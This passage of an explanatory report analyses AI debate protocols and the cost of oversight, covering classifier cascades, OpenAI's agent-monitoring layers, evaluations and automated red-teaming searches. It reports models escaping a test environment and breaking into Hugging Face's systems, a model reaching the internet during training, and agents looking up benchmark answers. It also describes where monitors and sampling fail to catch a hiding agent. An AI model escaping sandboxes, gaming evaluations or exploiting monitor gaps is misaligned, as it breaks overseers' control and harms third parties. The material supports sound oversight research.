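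*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor, which takes her very little computation. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

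In their solution, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to the size of the error. In the last round, human judgment determines the error.

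Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1, or by about 0.01 if she repeats the trick within that subclaim. So Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw from Bob if she can't find it either.

Bob's strategy can still take a lot of computation. The bound on the number of calls to models like Alice is proportional to

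q × 2³ᵠ × n × d³ / η²

where d is the number of levels in the debate and η is the extra reward that a dishonest Alice might still obtain. The part that depends on q is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and 10.7 billion for ten. This is an upper limit, and a real model may be able to give sensible estimates in one call. Even so, the claim that Bob needs only about as much computation as Alice holds only for a small, fixed number of subclaims.

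The protocol also requires stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. In a mathematical proof, a single false step can invalidate the conclusion, so ρ equals the number of steps.

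Stability affects how many debates training needs. If Bob guessed which of five subclaims was false at each of ten levels, he would find the flaw about once in 9.8 million debates. With ρ = 2, training needs on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal. With ρ = 5, as in a proof with five necessary steps at each level, the advantage over guessing disappears. Conclusions are most stable when they are supported by many pieces of evidence, but each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by more than eight.

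An unstable argument does not help a dishonest Alice, because Bob can still defeat it. But an honest Alice may lose with a correct argument if she cannot find a stable version of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could leave mathematical subclaims to a program that checks formal proofs and use debate for the rest.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs it, because each step requires knowing the true answers. An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, which three additional authors found and fixed.

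### A single model that forgets

All these protocols rely on one debater arguing for the truth, so an overseer who trusts neither model would want a proof that works with a single model. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents such proofs for tasks that involve human judgment, but their judge has to do substantially more work than in a debate.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's work by using the overseer's control of the machine the model runs on. The program saves the model's state just after the model has committed to a record of its computation. It queries one position in the record, restores the saved state and queries another. The restored state contains no trace of the earlier question, so the model cannot adjust false answers to fit it. The judge uses the answers to check that the record is consistent,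 then compares a random sample of the human judgments in the record with real ones.

Sampling works only if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judgments change. For a robust result to be false, more than that fraction of the recorded judgments must be wrong. If ε is 0.3, each sampled judgment has at least a 30% chance of exposing the false result, and the chance that 80 samples all fail to expose it is less than one in a trillion.

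Guan and colleagues tested this with the handwritten digits from the first debate experiment. A classifier that sees six pixels of an image stands in for the human, and the task is to find its majority verdict over many random sets of pixels.

| Classifier verdicts in the task | Verdicts the judge checks | Judge's time relative to doing the task directly | Model's time relative to doing the task directly |
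|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 75 | 172 | 237 |
| 1.05 million | 76 | 4.0 | 65 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.2 | 61 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

For the largest task, direct evaluation took 15.5 milliseconds. Under the protocol, the judge took 1.9 milliseconds and the model 0.9 seconds, so saving one second of the judge's time took about 67 seconds of the model's. For tasks with fewer than about seven million verdicts, the judge's part of the protocol alone took longer than direct evaluation.

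The comparison exaggerates the protocol's overhead because the program looked up every verdict in a stored table. If each verdict took a person one second, evaluating the largest task directly would take more than two years, while the judge would need 80 seconds of human time. The model would still have to predict all 67 million verdicts, but the protocol's own calculations would add relatively little to that computation.

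The test also overstates how useful the protocol is for this task. Guan and colleagues point out that the judge could estimate a majority by sampling about as many verdicts without the model's help. The protocol is needed when later questions depend on earlier answers, but the experiment includes no such questions. The researchers also chose images for which the vote was robust, and they did not count the work of saving and restoring the model, although the program restores it before every question. The guarantee would fail if the model could store notes outside the saved state.

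Requiring robustness excludes some of the tasks where oversight matters most. A misplaced comma in a contract, for example, can cost millions. If a single wrong judgment among a million decides the outcome, a random sample of 80 will miss it 99.99% of the time. In a debate, an opponent who knows where the error is can show it to the judge.

### Conditions on the task, the opponent and the judge

Cross-examination needs a record in which every step can be checked separately and correct steps guarantee a correct answer. Calculations, and reviews that follow written criteria, come close to this. A judgment that a research plan is promising usually doesn't, because it may depend on patterns that a model has learned but cannot turn into steps for a person to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves such cases open. Having the model write a plausible list of steps afterwards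 would not solve the problem, since the list may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

The opponent must also find the error. If Bob misses one false step in ten, 10% of the false answers get through, and the judge cannot distinguish them from correct ones. Checking more steps at random would not make up for this. If a record of a million steps contains one error, a thousand random checks would find it in one debate out of a thousand on average. Using two copies of the same model is risky because Bob may overlook the very steps that Alice got wrong.

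Since the verdict depends on one step, a judge who misjudges that step gives the wrong verdict. A vote among several experts reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones, and consistent mistakes are especially dangerous here because the debaters influence which step the judge sees. Suppose people misread one kind of step that occurs once in 100,000 steps. A record of a million steps contains about ten of them, and a dishonest Bob who knows this can always choose one. The judge would then be wrong in every such debate, despite judging 99.999% of steps correctly.

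Mistakes by the judge can also multiply during training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. They prove that debaters can learn some problems with d mistakes when the judge is always right, but make at least on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to about a thousand mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a hundred wrong labels would add not much more than a hundred mistakes.

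This is a worst case, and typical tasks may be easier. Lechner and colleagues also found problems that debaters cannot learn at all when they oppose each other but can learn after a fixed number of mistakes when they cooperate. A protocol that guarantees the honest side a winning strategy may therefore still be a poor way to train. If wrong verdicts do so much damage, an overseer with limited expert hours may do better to have several experts check each disputed step than to judge more debates.

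## What routine oversight and evaluation can afford

Companies that run language models already check very large numbers of outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for some of these checks, which use about 1% to 24% as much compute as producing the outputs. A seven-call debate about every answer could add several hundred percent, so companies would need to choose which outputs, if any, to debate.

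### Filters that read every exchange

Anthropic's best-documented filter screens for help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the original version, in which two classifiers fine-tuned from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku checked users' messages to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the answers it wrote. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Sonnet. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a similar figure, about 25%, for screening Sonnet with Haiku.

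Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap check reads everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c per exchange, the expensive one costs C, and a share e of exchanges goes on to the expensive check, the average cost is

c + eC

In the initial cascade, the first classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second classifier. The first used about a third as much compute as the second, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that average, so any large further saving had to come from it.

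They replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. With c close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average compute falls to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43.

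| System | Share sent to the expensive check | Compute overhead, original classifiers = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | – | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | – | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | about 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then the larger classifier | about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the original overhead, not of the compute used to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total overhead of roughly 1% of the compute for serving Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add a higher percentage to a model that takes less compute to serve.

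Reducing compute did not obviously weaken the filter. Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system that used the least compute and found 0.005 serious failures per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the original. The lower rate is based on a single failure, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

### Monitoring agents at work

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a higher figure for monitoring overhead, roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run models rather than update their weights). The figure is probably higher because OpenAI monitors agents, whose work is longer than a single answer and can go wrong in more ways. OpenAI had extended its monitoring after an incident in July, when models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and got into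 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

That percentage applies only to what OpenAI monitors: training and evaluation runs in which its most capable models use tools, and any use of Astra with tools, a model it had not yet released. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the total cost.

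OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four layers of monitoring that come before human responders: activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer also gets a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. Frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes. The reviewer checks them at the end of every turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space.

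At Opus 5.5 list prices, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, so a reviewer at the same price can read an agent's entire output once for 20% of what it cost to write. If OpenAI's costs have similar proportions, its 20% overhead would pay for about one full reading by a model as expensive as the agent. OpenAI presumably runs cheap checks on most activity and several expensive ones on a small part instead.

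None of the four layers that OpenAI names is a debate, and Anthropic's cascade does not contain one either. No example of routine debate turned up in either company's account, so there is no actual bill to compare with the 1% and the 20%. It is possible to estimate how much debate those budgets would allow. If each call in a seven-call debate costs as much as the original output, the debate costs seven times the output:

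| Overhead the developer accepts | Outputs it can debate, same model | Outputs it can debate, model at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 29% |
| 23.7% | 3.4% | 34% |

These shares assume that the whole overhead goes to debate and that choosing the outputs costs nothing.

With small enough debaters, a developer could afford to run a debate on every response. A million 300-token answers to 100-token questions would cost $6,400 at Opus 5.5 prices. The three-round debates that Lin and colleagues ran on a small open model cost $413 per million responses, or about 6% of that. But the experiment gives no evidence that such small models would find a subtle flaw in a much stronger model's work, and debaters that could find one would cost far more.

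### A million outputs

Some oversight requires compute for every output, and some requires it only once. Suppose a company calls a model judge once for each of a million outputs.

Spread over a million outputs, a one-off evolutionary search for a better judge prompt adds 0.00026 calls per output if it takes 260 calls (the middle of the counts for DEEVO). Even a Promptbreeder run of 300,000 calls adds only 0.3. The new prompt may well add more to the bill than the search did. If it is 50 tokens longer than the old one, a million judgments require 50 million extra input tokens, which cost $200 at Opus 5.5 prices without caching, compared with $13 for the 260-call search at five cents a call.

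A seven-call debate about every output takes 7 million calls. If the judge reads everything and only 2% of outputs go to debate, the total is

1,000,000 + 20,000 × 7 = 1,140,000

which is 14% more than using the judge alone. The shares of traffic in Anthropic's system suggest other places to put the debate:

| Outputs that get a debate | Number per million | Total calls, including one judge call per output |
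|---|---|---|
| All of them, with no separate judge | 1,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| The 10% that a small classifier passes on | 100,000 | 1,700,000 |
| The 5.5% that a probe passes on | 55,000 | 1,385,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 1,140,000 |
| The 0.05% that the whole system would refuse | 500 | 1,003,500 |

Debating refusals, as in the last row, takes almost no compute because the system refuses fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe escalates. Debate could reverse refusals of harmless requests that the classifiers misjudged, but it could not catch anything harmful that they let through. For most overseers, letting harmful content through is the worse mistake.

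### What the 2% depends on

Debating 2% of outputs is useful only if the judge flags enough of the bad ones. Suppose 10,000 of the million outputs are bad, and the judge flags 20,000 outputs that include 8,000 of them. A random 20,000 would include about 200. If debate correctly identifies 90% of those 8,000, the company catches 7,200 bad outputs, or 72%. Perfect debate would raise this only to 80%, because the other 2,000 are never debated. If the judge's flags had included only 3,000 bad outputs, debate could not have caught more than 30%.

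In general, the share of bad outputs caught is the judge's detection rate multiplied by the debate's. Improving the judge prompt can therefore catch more bad outputs than improving the debate. If a 260-call search raised the judge's detection rate from 80% to 85% with the same number of flags, 500 more bad outputs would reach the debate. Doubling the flagged share to 4% might have a similar effect, but it would take another 140,000 calls per million outputs.

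There is little experimental evidence that the selection will be good. Hu and colleagues could predict where a debate would do no harm, but not where it would help. Lail and Markham found that disagreement among a judge's own scores is only a weak sign of error.

The company also has to find out how many bad outputs the judge misses. OpenAI's random 5% sample is one way. In the example, the judge passes 980,000 outputs, 2,000 of them bad, so a 5% sample has 49,000 outputs and about 100 bad ones. That is enough to estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, provided that the check on the sample is accurate. Checking the sample by debate takes 343,000 calls, more than twice as many as the debates about flagged outputs. And if debate wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs, the sample produces about 490 false alarms alongside the 100 real misses, and people would have to sort through them.

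Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If the judge has missed four bad outputs among a million outputs, a 5% sample has an 81% chance of containing none of them. Those four could matter more than all the rest if each one shows an agent breaking into another company's systems.

A different approach is to have the agent ask for a check when it needs one. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while an overseer chooses whether to trust it or check. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks. Overman and Bayati prove that if both sides share a reward that penalises unsafe actions and each interaction, some pair of strategies is safe with the least possible oversight, and neither side gains by switching to another safe strategy. In simulated tasks with tools, two 30-billion-parameter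 models learned to ask and check mainly at risky steps.

This approach could greatly reduce the number of checks, but the overseer has no way to stop an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati designed it for unintended failures, such as people trusting an agent too much, not for an agent that hides what it is doing. Catching that kind of agent requires choosing what to check by a method the agent does not control, such as a probe or a random sample.

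### Evaluations and audits

Evaluations cost much more per item than routine checks, but developers run them once for each new model or agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, an average of about 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per attempt.

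*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later counted 242 complete runs across eight of those benchmarks, each run being one agent on one benchmark. The runs cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 each. Running one agent on all eight cost a median of roughly $800. Another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has each agent attempt each of its 89 tasks five times, for a total of 445 attempts.

Benchmark scores alone can mislead, so somebody has to read the logs. When Kapoor and colleagues had a model inspect the logs of four benchmarks, they found agents looking up the benchmark's answers online and booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also discovered that one of their own test setups had leaked data to the agent, but only after they had spent a significant amount on running it.

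Reviewing all 21,730 attempts with Opus 5.5 would cost roughly this much, counting only the tokens that the reviewers read from the records:

| Type of review | Cost | Compared with the evaluation itself |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of each record | $10,000 | 25% |
| Seven-call debate, no caching | $70,000 | 175% |
| Seven-call debate, with caching | $15,500 | 39% |

The true costs would probably be lower, because the 2.5 billion tokens are likely to include a lot of text that the agents reread. With caching, debating a long record costs about 50% more than reading it once, because six of the seven calls read the record at a twentieth of the usual price. For evaluations of this kind, cost is therefore a weaker objection to debate than the possibility that the extra calls find nothing a single reading would miss.

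The same is true of automated audits. In Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom, one model puts another into test situations and a judge model scores the transcripts. Suppose an audit consists of 30 exchanges between auditor and target, with 300 tokens per message, and each model rereads the whole conversation before it writes. At Opus 5.5 prices, the conversation costs about $2.48 without caching, and one verdict costs 8 cents. Replacing the verdict with a seven-call debate raises the total from $2.56 to about $3.05. For a hundred such conversations, the difference is about $50.

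### Searching for failures

Evolutionary search can also generate the test situations. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) evolves a grid of prompts, with one cell for each combination of risk type and request style. A model rewrites prompts from the grid, and a rewrite replaces the prompt in its cell if it draws a worse response from the system under test. The grid keeps the search from repeatedly finding the same failure.

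A search with 2,000 proposals takes 6,000 calls if each proposal needs one call to write the prompt, one to get a response and one to judge it. If the tested version then produces a million outputs, the search adds 0.006 calls per output. Judging each response with a seven-call debate instead would raise the total to 18,000 calls, or 0.018 per output, which is still very little.

Testing agents costs more because every proposal requires a full attempt at a task. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, 2,000 attempts cost about $3,700. A developer that repeated the search for 50 versions in a year would spend about $184,000. A large developer can afford this, but an academic group might have to use fewer proposals or test fewer versions.

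Developers already automate some of this work, though not necessarily with evolutionary methods. The training data in *Constitutional Classifiers* included attacks generated by automated testing, and OpenAI says it is investing in using its own models to continuously test the boundaries of its research environments. Neither source gives a budget for these searches. Compute is unlikely to limit them, because each output requires little compute even under generous assumptions. The judge is a more serious limit, because a search can exploit its mistakes, as the scheduling programs did with their scorer's.

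### Human hours

Human review costs far more than debate. Suppose an expert who costs $100 an hour takes ten minutes to check an output. Reviewing a million outputs would take 167,000 hours, or more than 90 people working for a year, and cost $16.7 million. A seven-call debate with Opus 5.5 costs an estimated 6.6 cents on a question with 2,000 tokens of source text, so running one for each output would cost $66,000. That amount would pay for expert review of about 4,000 outputs, or 0.4% of them.

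Whether debate is affordable therefore depends on what it replaces. It is far more expensive than a probe, which adds almost no cost, but it costs about one 250th as much as an expert and could pay for itself by saving even a small share of the expert's time. To save that time, debate would have to be reliable enough for the expert to skip some outputs, and experiments have not established this for the tasks that experts usually review.

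Developers mostly use people for one-off tests. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to defeat their prototype, and an estimated 183 actively participated. They spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and received $95,000. That averages about $20 an hour, but the program paid mainly for successful reports, so many participants would have received little or nothing. The payments equal 9.5 cents per output if spread over a million outputs, and about a hundredth of a cent if spread over a billion.

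### Do falling prices remove the limit?

Prices for strong models have fallen fast. Kapoor and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in September 2025. A year later, Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, 73% less. A one-off search with the same number and length of proposals therefore now costs about a quarter as much.

Routine oversight benefits less, because the amount of text to check is growing too. If outputs become four times as long and twice as numerous, reading them costs more than twice as much despite that drop in price. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why longer work also needs more thorough checks. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and restored it only after adding monitoring of trajectories,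 the full sequences of an agent's steps.

The number of tokens a monitor reads can grow faster than the trajectory it is checking. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and a monitor checks it after every 10,000. If the monitor reads only the new part each time, it reads 100,000 tokens. If it rereads everything from the beginning, it reads 550,000, and for a trajectory twice as long, 2.1 million. Caching lowers the price of rereading but does not change how fast the number of tokens grows.

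Lower prices also leave the percentage overhead unchanged, because they reduce the costs of producing and checking an output by the same factor. A debate among copies of the monitored model costs about seven times as much as the output whether a million tokens cost $20 or 20 cents, so a developer that sets aside 1% of its compute for checks can still debate only about one output in 700. The overhead falls only if checking an output takes less compute relative to producing it. Anthropic cut its overhead from 23.7% to about 1% this way, by reusing the model's own calculations and sending fewer exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

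Smaller debaters would have the same effect if they were good enough. Small models keep improving, but so do the models they would have to check. The overhead depends on the gap between the two, and a lower price per token doesn't indicate how large that gap is.

### Before an action or after it

Debate can be too slow to use even when the budget allows it. The classifiers that screen a chatbot's answers score each answer while the model is still writing it, so they can stop the answer partway through. In Morandi's tests, five-round debates among three frontier models took 42 to 53 seconds, which is a long time to hold back a chat message. If an agent takes 200 actions and waits 45 seconds for a debate before each one, the task takes two and a half hours longer. Debating only the four riskiest actions would add three minutes.

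Many harmful acts take long enough that a slightly delayed check still helps. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. The alerted teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, so a one-minute debate before the alert would have made no practical difference.

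The replay is a favorable case, since OpenAI already knew what its monitors had to find. A second case came from live training in September, when a model reached the internet through a misconfigured system. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But 15 minutes is too late for an action that takes effect immediately, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. For these actions, a check has to finish before the agent acts, so a fast judge or a short list of actions that require approval is more practical than a debate about every action.

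In an audit after the fact, total computing time is the limit, and the wait for each item hardly matters. *RAIL* (2026) describes a classifier that rates how close an AI project is to practical use. It breaks the judgment into several steps and takes about 131 seconds per document on one graphics card, compared with 22 seconds for a single pass by the same model. At those speeds, one card would need about four years to rate a million documents in steps, or eight and a half months in single passes. With 1,500 cards, the slower method would take about a day. *RAIL* considers the extra time acceptable for labeling in batches, where each document needs rating only once, and suggests a single pass with a fixed rule check for interactive use.
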